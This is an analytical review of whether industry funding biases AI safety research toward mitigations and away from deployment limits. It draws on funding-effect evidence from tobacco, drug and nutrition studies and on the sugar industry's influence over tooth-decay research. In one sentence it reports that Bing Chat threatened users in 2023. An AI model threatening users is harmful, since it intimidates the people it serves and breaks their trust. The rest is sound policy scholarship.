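# Does industry-funded AI safety research favour mitigations over limits on deployment?

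## What counts as a mitigation, a restriction and industry funding

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. The companies that build and sell these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, do much of this research themselves and support more of it at universities and nonprofits. They also earn their income from deployment, which means putting the systems into use. Critics suspect that this biases the research towards ways of making a released system safer and away from reasons not to release it. Researchers have documented similar bias in studies funded by tobacco, drug and food companies. There is much less direct evidence for AI. No known study has sorted AI safety papers by whether their findings imply a limit on deployment, so much of the argument rests on analogy with other industries.

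The question matters because decisions about release depend on evidence about risk, and the companies that make those decisions hold much of the evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, that developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model performed in internal tests, but do not disclose much of this. Search engines and social media pose the same difficulty. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that in most other scientific problems of global scale, the industry that might face regulation does not also generate and control the data.

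When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he called for an approach grounded in empirical evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that policy needs evidence, but they argue that the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies disclose selectively and partly because some harms are hard to measure. As a result, they argue, a very high standard of proof leads to the neglect of certain risks.

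### Mitigations, restrictions and the findings behind them

A mitigation is a measure that reduces harm while the product stays in use, such as a filter on a chatbot's answers, training that makes a model refuse certain requests, or monitoring that catches misuse. A deployment restriction limits whether, when, where or to whom a company releases a product, and includes delays, withdrawals and bans. A restriction-implying finding is a result that, if accepted, gives a reason to limit deployment and not only to add a mitigation.

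Whether a finding is restriction-implying depends on the result, whatever recommendation follows it. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies ran tests before release and could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, perhaps rightly, but the test results were still a reason to hold the models back. A paper that reported such a test and ended by proposing a better filter would still contain a restriction-implying finding. A paper showing that a new filter catches 95 per cent of harmful requests where the old one caught 90 would normally not, unless the remaining 5 per cent could do grave damage. Careful readers might disagree about whether it could, so any study that sorts papers this way needs several readers and a measure of how often they agree.

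Official documents distinguish mitigations from restrictions differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces part of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, a developer that judges a model's risks unacceptable must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it "as necessary", then add mitigations and assess the risk again. But the code's examples of "safety mitigations" include staged access, such as opening a model only to vetted users, alongside output filters and refusal training. Counting mitigations by searching papers for the word would therefore include some restrictions and overstate the preference for mitigations.

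Staged release is a restriction, though its weight varies. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI opened its model GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken two new models offline to comply with a government directive against their use by foreign nationals. It then won permission to offer one of them, Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both companies were limiting who could use a model and when. But OpenAI described its limit as a temporary step before wider release within weeks, which burdens a company far less than a lasting withdrawal. A tally of restrictions should therefore record how long each limit lasts and how many would-be users it shuts out, because giving temporary and lasting limits equal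 weight would mislead.

An identity check can be either a mitigation or a restriction. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) describes a policy under which Anthropic may ask for a passport or driver's licence and a selfie from a small subset of users whose accounts it has flagged but not banned. The company presented the check as a way for people who would otherwise face suspension to appeal. This is a mitigation because the product stays on sale to the same public and the check lets some users keep access they would otherwise lose. A rule that opened a model only to people with verified credentials would be a restriction, even if it used the same software to check their documents.

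A developer can also remove a dangerous skill from the model itself. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data prevented models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. This filtering is a mitigation because the company can still release the model to everyone on the planned date. A vaccine researcher might reasonably disagree with that label if the released model lacked knowledge they needed. If the company kept an unfiltered version for approved laboratories, the restriction would apply only to that version.

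The last awkward case is a safeguard that takes so much work that it delays the launch. According to the same review, a company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. A finding is restriction-implying if it supports the rule "do not release until this works", even though the eventual remedy is a mitigation. If it supports only "this would help", and the engineers happen to finish late, the delay is an ordinary part of building a mitigation.

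### Forms of industry funding

Industry funding is support, financial or otherwise, from a company with a stake in the result. Employment is the most direct form. Scientists at technology companies generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), which announces a new charitable fund, Anthropic says it keeps its safety research in-house because such work has both a public benefit and "for-profit value". This shows that the company has a stake in the research, but not that the research is skewed.

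Grants and fellowships go to researchers outside the company, while collaboration also gives the company a say in the work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a project on Meta's platforms in which two academic leads chose their own team, but only from people who had worked with Meta on an earlier data-sharing scheme, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's outside observer called this "independence by permission". Access to data or models counts as support even without payment, because a researcher who cannot do the study without it has as much to lose as one who depends on a grant. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) stresses how valuable the companies' large-scale usage data is, though several of the experts interviewed for it doubted the neutrality of industry research.

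Studies of industry influence usually capture only part of this. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) identifies company ties from authors' affiliations and funding statements. This method misses access, past employment and anything authors leave out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than a thousand recipients of Meta funding or fellowships on the company's research blog, but only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its money. One figure counts people and the other papers, so the shortfall can't be measured exactly, but a thousand funded researchers would ordinarily write far more than 472 papers. Authors may also omit side positions. Seventeen academics signed an article urging a high standard of evidence for AI policy, and Casper and colleagues counted five whose ties to for-profit companies the article did not list.

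Researchers' convictions and ambitions can also influence their work, but Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, offer three rules of thumb for telling these interests apart from conflicts of interest. First, a scientist can in principle remove a conflict of interest, for example by selling shares, but cannot shed their training. Second, a conflict pushes in a consistent direction. Third, sponsorship can spread one viewpoint across a whole literature, while a personal belief mostly affects the holder's own work. The third rule fits AI safety less neatly than medicine, since a charity with strong views about AI could also spread a viewpoint, possibly one that favours restriction. That bias would be worth measuring, but the charity's money would not count as industry funding.

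Charitable money that began as technology shares is harder to classify. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, set up Coefficient Giving, which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include AI safety. According to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, a spokesperson said the couple had moved their Anthropic stake into an unnamed nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. Anthropic has committed 5 per cent of its shares to a fund that it wholly owns. Its staff have also pledged shares, and its seven founders have promised 80 per cent of theirs, although the company's stock-market filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The value of such giving closely follows the share price. According to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*,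 the company's fund, staff pledges and matching gifts were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share, and about $144 billion a few days later at $87.64.

A workable test for industry funding is whether the funder would have less to give if a finding cut the company's value. Grants from the fund that Anthropic owns would clearly count. Donors who still hold shares have a less direct stake and belong in a separate category. Donors who sold their shares long ago have no financial stake, though they may still feel loyal to the company. Coefficient Giving's category depends on whether its budget still draws on the transferred shares.

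### Three claims and five points of entry

People who say that industry funding holds back unwelcome research may mean that company-backed researchers produce fewer findings that imply restrictions, that a smaller share of these findings are published, or that other researchers cite the published ones less. Any of these could be true without the others. Readers cannot tell low production from low publication using the published literature alone, because a study that nobody ran and a paper that a company's lawyers stopped are both missing from it. Modest gaps at each stage also compound. If company research produced 80 per cent as many such findings as independent research of the same size, published them at 80 per cent of the independent rate, and drew 80 per cent as many citations per paper, its findings would receive about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of the citations that the independent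 ones did.

Bias can enter the production of research through the choice of question, researcher or design. Food companies' projects illustrate the choice of question. In a study that *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* summarises, 40 per cent of the projects they sponsored concerned lack of exercise as a health risk, and 10 per cent concerned highly processed food. Similarly, the sugar industry paid for dental research into ways of preventing tooth decay other than eating less sugar. A company can also bias research without changing the question, by supporting scientists whose honest methods already tend to give results it likes.

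Industry influence is harder to see in a study's design. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the statistical thresholds in different studies of Meta's platforms. One internal study of benefits to well-being accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, where the p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. The 2020 election collaboration looked for possible harms and corrected strictly for the number of tests it ran. A 2.6 per cent drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform had a p-value of 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after, so the researchers reported it as not significant. The correction is good practice, but the problem is holding evidence of harm to a stricter standard than evidence of benefit.

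At the publication stage, a company can say nothing. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft never issued a public report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Later researchers build on the published work that gets cited, and new studies often borrow their designs from well-known older ones, so a slant in citation can influence research that no company paid for.

*Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* defines a funding effect as a statistical association between industry sponsorship and results or conclusions that favour the sponsor, regardless of the quality of the methods. Publication bias is the distortion caused when some findings are less likely than others to be published, and it is one likely cause of a funding effect. Agenda bias is a shift in which questions researchers study. Every published answer can still be correct, and comparing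 company and independent papers on the same question won't reveal the shift.

### Odds ratios and risk ratios

Studies of the funding effect usually report an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Conclusion suits the payer | Conclusion does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-funded papers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Independent papers | 30 | 70 | 100 |

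The risk ratio divides one proportion by the other. Here it is 60/100 divided by 30/100, or 2, so company-funded papers are twice as likely to suit the payer. The odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, where the odds are the number of papers that suit the payer divided by the number that do not. The odds here are 60/40 (1.5) and 30/70 (about 0.43), so the odds ratio is 3.5. A value of 1 on either measure means no difference. The two measures are close when the outcome is rare and differ more as it becomes common. With 2 papers in 100 against 1 in 100, for example, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.02.

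Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, writes that the odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher in drink studies that the manufacturers funded. This does not mean that such an outcome was four to eight times as likely, because an odds ratio can be much larger than the risk ratio for the same data. For example, *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles* found results favourable to the food industry in 55.6 per cent of articles with industry involvement and in 9.7 per cent of a sample without it. The risk ratio is about 5.7 and the odds ratio about 11.7.

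In the same nutrition study, unfavourable findings were about equally common in both groups of articles. The industry papers had more favourable findings, mostly in place of neutral ones. A finding that implies a restriction is unfavourable to the company, so a higher rate of favourable results in industry-funded AI safety research would not by itself show that such findings are missing.

### When a preference is a bias

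A preference for mitigations is a bias only if it departs from what the evidence warrants. A filter that stops nearly all misuse and leaves legitimate users alone is better than a ban, and research that says so is correct regardless of who funded it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are critical of industry influence, hold that policies which threaten an industry's profits need clear evidence of harm and a lack of good alternatives. A mitigation that works is a good alternative. They also cite cigarette filters as a partly effective remedy whose benefits an industry exaggerated. A count of papers would not distinguish research on mitigations that work from research on remedies whose benefits are exaggerated.

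Comparing company papers with independent ones on the same question is useful but limited. If company researchers found a safeguard adequate far more often than independent researchers who tested it on the same model, at least one group would be wrong, but we couldn't tell which from the comparison alone, because independent researchers can also overstate a danger. A better check is how well the safeguard works after release against people who are trying to get round it.

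## How much funding shifts conclusions in tobacco, drug and nutrition research

Tobacco research has one of the widest gaps between industry-linked and independent conclusions. Reviews published between 1980 and 1995 reached different conclusions about whether passive smoking was harmful. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined whether this was related to the reviews' quality, their authors' affiliations or some other feature. The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that 39 of the 106 reviews concluded that passive smoking does no harm. Of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry affiliations, 29 (94 per cent) reached that conclusion, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 per cent). The risk ratio is about 7 and the odds ratio about 94.

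The reviewers all drew on much the same research, so the tobacco-linked authors can't simply have had more favourable data. But they could choose which studies to discuss, because very few of the reviews used a systematic method. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for the work, so most readers could not take the funding into account. The counts do not show that money changed anyone's mind, because tobacco companies may have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger and paid them to write more.

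### Drug and device studies

Drug research offers far more data, and the gap is smaller. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review of medical evidence for Cochrane, covered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The table gives its pooled risk ratios. The 95 per cent interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, so if it includes 1, there may be no difference.

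| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% interval | Papers pooled | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | No rating given |

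Industry-funded studies reported favourable efficacy results about a quarter more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions about a third more often. Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

The evidence on harms is much weaker. Four papers are too few to show that industry and non-industry studies have similar harms results, which is how Lundh and colleagues describe them. The confidence interval ranges from industry studies being a third less likely to report reassuring results about harm to their being almost three times as likely. This makes it harder to reason from drugs to AI, because a finding of harm is the kind that might justify a restriction.

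An older estimate looks much larger. Bekelman and colleagues found a pooled odds ratio of 3.6 (interval 2.63 to 4.91) for conclusions that favour industry, as Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007) report in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*. Much of the difference may come from using an odds ratio rather than a risk ratio. If 65 per cent of independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, a risk ratio of 1.34 would put the industry share at 87 per cent, and the odds ratio would also be about 3.6.

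*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined the 600 trials published since 2019 that had the most citations by December 2022. Companies funded 409 of them at least in part, and 364 of those (89 per cent) had conclusions favouring the sponsor's treatment. The share was 92 per cent for trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent for trials funded by industry and others together.

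These figures have no independent comparison group, because a trial with no industry-sponsored treatment has no sponsor to favour. The 89 per cent probably also overstates the rate for all industry trials, since a trial is more likely to become famous if the treatment works. Siena and colleagues also counted a result as favourable when a trial designed to show that a treatment was no worse than an existing one succeeded in showing it.

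### The same question under different sponsors

All these comparisons mix how a sponsor's studies turn out with which studies the sponsor chooses to pay for. One way to separate the two is to compare trials within a single meta-analysis, where all the trials address roughly the same question. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies of this kind, covering 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials. It used a ratio of odds ratios, which divides the treatment effect in commercially funded trials by the effect in the others. A value below 1 means that the commercially funded trials showed the larger benefit.

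The researchers found no clear difference overall, with a ratio of 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06). But the result depended on how the underlying studies had assessed industry funding. The ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17) in studies that looked only at whether a company had paid. In studies that looked at the risk of the funder influencing the trial, it was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an average exaggeration of 12 per cent. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, which makes it more credible, but they ask for confirmation because their overall result contradicts earlier work.

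*Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes a larger project, still under way, with a database of 4,936 trials from 554 meta-analyses. The largest study in the database gives a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), which suggests some exaggeration of effects in commercial trials. However, that study supplies only about a fifth of the data, and more than a third of the trials in the database do not report their funding.

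Tamar Oostrom's *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024) comes closer to a causal estimate by comparing differently funded trials of the same pairs of drugs. For example, the drug company Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. Effexor did better in one of the three trials of the same two drugs that had other funding.

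Oostrom estimated the effect of sponsorship from 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. All were randomised and double-blind, so neither patients nor assessors knew who was taking which drug. In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that involved its maker, 47 per cent of patients responded to the drug and 31 per cent to placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker's involvement, the figures were 25 and 23 per cent, a gap of 2 points. The difference between the gaps, 14 points, is the estimated effect of sponsorship for paroxetine against placebo.

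Across all the pairs, a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its maker was involved, which is about half the average advantage of a drug over its comparator (0.35 standard deviations). A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in its trial, compared with an average likelihood of 39 per cent.

The estimate remains positive in several checks, but its size varies. It falls to about 0.15 when the data include only trials published after a drug's approval, and to 0.10 when larger trials get more weight. For antipsychotics alone it is 0.09, which is not distinguishable from zero. The effect is larger when Oostrom compares companies only with one another (0.25) than when the comparison includes trials without company funding (0.16). This makes sense if each company's trials favour its own drug, because two rivals' trials would then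 be biased in opposite directions.

That may also help explain why Nejstgaard and colleagues found so little overall. A label such as "commercially funded" can cover trials paid for by a drug's maker and trials paid for by a competitor, and their opposite biases would partly cancel out. Psychiatric trials might also be unusually open to influence, since they measure success by an observer's rating of the patient's mood or behaviour.

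Sponsors were not randomly assigned to Oostrom's trials, and company trials could differ in ways that the published reports do not record, such as how closely staff monitored the patients. But the company trials and the trials they are compared with test the same drug against the same comparator and measure the same main outcome, which rules out many explanations that don't involve the sponsor's influence. Oostrom attributes most of the effect to companies leaving disappointing trials unpublished. The effect fell from 0.22 to about 0.07 after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. This is consistent with Oostrom's explanation, although other rules and norms also changed over that period.

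### Food and drink

Nutrition studies have found some large differences between industry-funded and other research, but in small samples. Lesser and colleagues examined 206 articles about soft drinks, juice and milk published between 1999 and 2003. Two researchers judged each article's conclusions without seeing who funded it, and a third classified the sponsors without seeing the conclusions. Among studies that gave people a drink or one of its components and measured the response, 37 per cent of those with no industry funding reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with none of those funded only by industry.

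Across all types of article, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.61 times as high with industry funding as with independent funding (confidence interval 1.27 to 45.73). The interval is wide because only 76 articles had purely industry or purely independent funding, and the calculation excluded those with neutral conclusions. Lesser and colleagues therefore have good evidence that industry-funded articles reached favourable conclusions more often, but very little evidence of how much more often.

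*The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles*, the much larger study of ten nutrition journals, found favourable results far more often in industry-linked articles than in others, but it has a different weakness. It compared 196 industry-linked articles with 196 others from the same journals without matching them by topic. A company that sells a supplement will tend to pay for studies of its benefits, while an independent researcher may be describing what teenagers eat. Part of the gap reflects those different questions. The coders also had to judge the independent articles against the interests of the food industry as a whole, because those articles had no industry sponsor.

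Chartres and colleagues (2016) pooled earlier comparisons of sponsored and independent nutrition studies and estimated a risk ratio of 1.31 for favourable conclusions (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.72). That is almost the same as the 1.34 that Lundh and colleagues found for drugs and devices, but the nutrition estimate is less precise. Its interval just includes 1, so it is not statistically significant. This doesn't show that funding has no effect in nutrition research, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that.

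Some comparisons find little or no association between funding and conclusions. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* (Mugambi, Musekiwa and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics (live bacteria) or prebiotics (ingredients that feed such bacteria). Funding had no significant association with most clinical outcomes or with the trials' overall conclusions. The exceptions were reported antibiotic use and conclusions about weight gain. This is a counterexample to the idea that industry money always tilts findings, but a limited one. Only 11 of the trials had independent funding, while 40 had industry support and 16 named no source, so the review could easily have missed a gap as large as the one found for drugs.

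Recent work on meat suggests the opposite. López-Moreno and colleagues (2025) reviewed trials of unprocessed red meat and risk factors for heart disease. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle reports in *Industry-funding analysis of the week* (2025) that 66 per cent of the 44 studies had links to the meat industry. Studies with conflicts of interest had 3.75 times the odds of a favourable or neutral outcome (1.62 to 8.67).

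A broader review by Navid Teimouri and colleagues covered 500 studies of meat and health, 78 of which had industry ties. According to Nestle's website, Food Politics, the studies with ties were 16 times more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Sentient Media reports that 75 per cent of the industry-funded studies were favourable and only one was unfavourable. The favourable share of the other studies would then be under 5 per cent if 16 is a risk ratio, or about 16 per cent if it is an odds ratio. The gap is large either way, but as with the ten journals, it may partly reflect a difference in the questions the two groups of studies addressed.

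### Why sound methods do not remove the effect

In drug research, industry-funded studies are run at least as carefully as others by the usual measures. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how the two groups randomised patients, concealed the allocation, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Industry studies did better on blinding, with a risk ratio of 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) for meeting the standard. They conclude that the biases covered by the usual checklists cannot explain the link between funding and conclusions.

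Such checklists mostly assess how well a study answers its question, and much less whether the question was fair. In the red meat trials, for example, 16 of the 23 that compared red meat with other animal protein found a neutral effect, while 7 of the 10 that compared it with plant protein found an unfavourable one. A company can therefore build up a reassuring literature about beef by funding well-designed trials that compare it only with chicken or fish.

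Drug companies have similar choices. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021) lists the comparator, dose, patients, trial length and outcome measure. A rival drug at too low a dose will look weak, and a short trial may end before a side effect appears. According to Sismondo, Merck used most of these techniques to improve one or another of its trials of the painkiller rofecoxib. Oostrom did not find that dose, trial length or the kinds of patients enrolled explained the sponsorship effect in psychiatric trials, but that analysis compared trials of the same pairs of drugs, so it could not measure the effect of choosing the comparator. Outside those pairs, Oostrom found that companies did test their drugs against weaker competitors.

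There is more room for bias in interpreting results than in reporting them. Researchers can report a trial's numbers accurately but summarise them too favourably, which would produce the weaker agreement between results and conclusions that Lundh and colleagues found in industry-funded studies. Selective publication can also distort a literature even when every paper in it is sound.

A funder's control over a study probably matters more than the payment itself. Sismondo notes that 70 to 75 per cent of drug companies' spending on trials goes to contract research organisations, which run trials for clients, rather than to independent researchers as grants. "Sponsorship" in this literature therefore often means that the company or its contractor designed, ran and analysed the study. Nejstgaard and colleagues found that trials exaggerated benefits where the funder was likely to have influenced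 them, but not where a company had only paid for them. If the same holds for AI, research by a company's own staff deserves more scrutiny than research by a university group with an unrestricted grant.

### Do sponsors simply back products that work?

Oostrom cites an average cost of $35 million for a late-stage drug trial, so a company has good reason not to fund one it expects to fail. If companies are good at predicting which drugs will work, their trials will succeed more often than other people's, even if nobody distorts the research. *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* likewise argues that industry influence should not count as a separate form of bias, because researchers have identified no clear mechanism and lack compelling evidence of a systematic error in the sponsor's favour.

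Lisa Bero, a co-author of the Cochrane review, treats bias as a systematic deviation from the truth, according to the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). On that definition, a high rate of favourable results is not evidence of bias if the products really are better. A gap between industry-funded and independent studies could therefore come from companies testing better drugs. Oostrom finds that companies do test more effective drugs, which explains part of the raw association. Sismondo reasons that the gap must come from industry bias because independent funding has no consistent slant, but that does not rule out a difference in the drugs tested.

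Sponsors' skill at choosing drugs does not explain all of the effect. Oostrom's estimate of 0.17 compares the same drug under different funding, so the choice of drug can't account for it. Choosing promising drugs also wouldn't make a company's conclusions match its own results less closely. The explanation fits reviews even less well, because reviewers assess products that others have already studied.

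*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) examined 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. All four reviews with funding from the sweetener industry reached favourable conclusions, while all four with funding from competing industries, sugar and water, reached unfavourable ones. Eight reviews is a tiny sample, but the two groups of sponsors had opposite interests in the same product, and each review's conclusion favoured its sponsor. Differences in methodological quality did not explain the split, since most of the reviews had a similarly high risk of bias.

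In the same study, only one of the 23 reviews with no declared industry sponsor had results favourable to the drinks, but 15 had favourable conclusions. This was partly because Mandrioli and colleagues counted "the evidence is inconclusive" as favourable. Their choice is defensible, because a product normally stays on sale while the evidence remains uncertain. But it would give a cautious independent reviewer the same score as a paid defender of the product.

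A company can also benefit from a modest result. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol. The estimated effect was 1.99 in 23 studies with non-industry sponsors and 0.73 in three with only industry sponsors. With so few industry studies, the gap could be due to chance or a difference in design. But a company that uses animal results to decide whether to pay for human trials could lose a lot of money if those results overstate a drug's effect. Similarly, an AI company might want accurate results from internal safety tests even if it preferred reassuring ones in public.

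### Favouring a product and favouring a mitigation

All of these measurements concern whether a result or conclusion favours a product, which is different from whether it favours a mitigation over a deployment restriction. An AI company's researchers might report that a model gives dangerous instructions, then show that a new filter stops most of them. Lesser and colleagues called an article unfavourable only if it contained nothing positive about the product, and favourable only if it contained nothing negative, so they would probably have classed this paper as neutral. The study of ten nutrition journals had a "mixed" category that would fit it. If a field published hundreds of such papers, all recommending filters and none recommending delay, neither method would detect a preference.

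The passive smoking reviews are the closest match to the question about AI, because they assessed whether a product harms people, and evidence of harm supports limits on where people may use it. But the count recorded only whether a reviewer accepted that passive smoking is harmful, so two reviewers who accepted this but disagreed about banning smoking in workplaces would have received the same score.

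## When industries paid for research into alternatives to restriction

A company that accepts its product does harm can fund research into remedies that don't reduce sales, instead of research that might lead people to buy less of the product. The American sugar industry did this with tooth decay. Its history is the closest known parallel to the suspected bias in industry-funded AI safety research, because the industry had a stake in whether research favoured mitigations or restriction. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) reconstructs this history from 319 documents in the papers of Roger Adams, a chemist who advised the industry's research body until 1971.

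### Sugar and the National Caries Program

By 1950 the Sugar Research Foundation acknowledged evidence that sugar played a part in tooth decay. It noted in its annual report that until recently most dentists had thought people could control decay only by eating less carbohydrate, especially sugar. The foundation aimed to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake".

This became urgent after 1966, when the National Institute of Dental Research, a US government agency, began planning what became the National Caries Program. The goal was to eradicate tooth decay (caries) within ten years. In October 1967 the institute's advisory council named three areas to work on: making mouth bacteria less harmful, delivering fluoride and changing people's diets. Diet worried the industry most. Robert Stephan, a scientist at the institute, was developing an animal test to compare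 how much decay ordinary foods cause, and earlier research suggested that foods containing sucrose (table sugar) would rank among the worst.

From 1967 to 1970 the foundation helped fund Project 269, which Bertram Cohen led at the Royal College of Surgeons of England. Mouth bacteria turn sucrose into dextrans, sticky molecules that hold plaque on the teeth. Cohen's team used monkeys to develop an enzyme that breaks up dextrans and a vaccine against decay. Either would have let people go on eating sugar, and one idea was to mix the enzyme with sugar and sprinkle it on desserts. The foundation contributed only $12,000. Most of the $120,000 annual budget came from the chocolate and confectionery industries.

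Both remedies had doubtful prospects. The institute's own scientists had found the enzyme promising in rodents, but a vaccine had failed in hamsters, and by 1962 they were suggesting that other measures would be needed. In June 1969 the foundation invited a dental professor, G. Neil Jenkins, to review the field at a symposium. Jenkins was sceptical about both the enzyme and the vaccine, and thought fluoridation was the only well-established method that did not depend on the patient's cooperation. Later that year the foundation sent the institute a report that promoted the enzyme and the vaccine anyway, along with fluoride and dental sealants, and played down the feasibility of eating less sugar.

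The foundation also had unusually good access to the institute. In October 1969 it convened a panel of experts on tooth decay, the same month a committee at the institute met to set research priorities. Eight of the committee's nine members also sat on the foundation's panel. The ninth, Robert Fitzgerald, had done the research that singled out sucrose as the worst cause of decay on smooth tooth surfaces. The panel still recommended a study of how much decay different carbohydrate foods cause. The foundation recorded the recommendation but left it off its final list of major approaches.

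In 1971 the institute issued its first call for research contracts under the programme. Kearns and colleagues compared the call with the foundation's report line by line and found that the institute had used 78 per cent of the report. Of the 274 lines in the call that described research priorities, 110 (40 per cent) copied or closely paraphrased the report, about a third of them word for word. The 40 per cent figure is the better guide to the industry's part in the programme because it measures how much of the institute's text came from the industry, and it is still remarkable for a government document.

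The call did not cover developing a test to rank foods by how much decay they cause. Basil Bibby, a member of the institute's committee, had reviewed 12 ways of measuring this at a workshop in March 1970, and nobody there had argued against developing a standard test. Bibby recalled in 1990 that the institute had approved "one or two small research grants" on the subject and hundreds of generous awards for other work. As a result, he said, no American group had enough money to study it properly. His own field had lost out, which may have biased his account.

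The institute finally began work on a standard test in 1977. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission proposed limits on advertising foods that cause tooth decay to children, and in 1980 federal health officials proposed banning such foods from schools. Both proposals failed, mainly because of lobbying, but commentators also blamed the lack of a standard way to identify harmful foods. The lack of research had become an argument against restriction. The equivalent in AI would be a shortage of agreed tests for deciding when a system is too dangerous to release.

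### Did the industry change the institute's mind?

The institute may have needed little persuading. It had investigated enzymes and vaccines before Project 269 began. In September 1969, before the foundation submitted its report, the institute's scientific director, Richard Greulich, told an industry symposium that eliminating sucrose would work in principle but was "not practical as a public health measure". He also described the remedies that the institute found promising, including the enzyme. The foundation therefore knew much about what the institute favoured, and some of the matching text may be the industry's restatement of the institute's own ideas. Kearns and colleagues say it is unclear why the institute thought cutting sugar was impractical.

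Some of the mitigations also deserved the money. Sealants and fluoride applied to the teeth were the most successful measures the programme funded, and decay among children fell by more than 30 per cent between a survey in the early 1970s and another in 1980, when 64 per cent of children still had decay. A programme with no industry contact would surely have backed fluoride. Other remedies were less successful. Enzyme mouth rinses that had worked in animals had failed in people by 1976, and by 1978 the institute had stopped its trials of phosphates added to food because the phosphates didn't work.

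The missing food test is therefore the strongest evidence of agenda bias, since industry influence isn't needed to explain the institute's enthusiasm for fluoride. But Kearns and colleagues cite no document in which the industry asked the institute to drop the test. They also had the files of only one adviser to one trade association and could not interview the people involved.

### Smoking bans and ventilation

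While the dental institute was planning its programme, the National Cancer Institute was trying to develop a less hazardous cigarette. It invited tobacco companies to help plan the work because they knew the product and would have to manufacture any safer version. According to Kearns and colleagues, the companies used this role to oppose funding for projects that threatened them, such as programmes to help people stop smoking. They also withheld what they knew about the biological effects of smoke.

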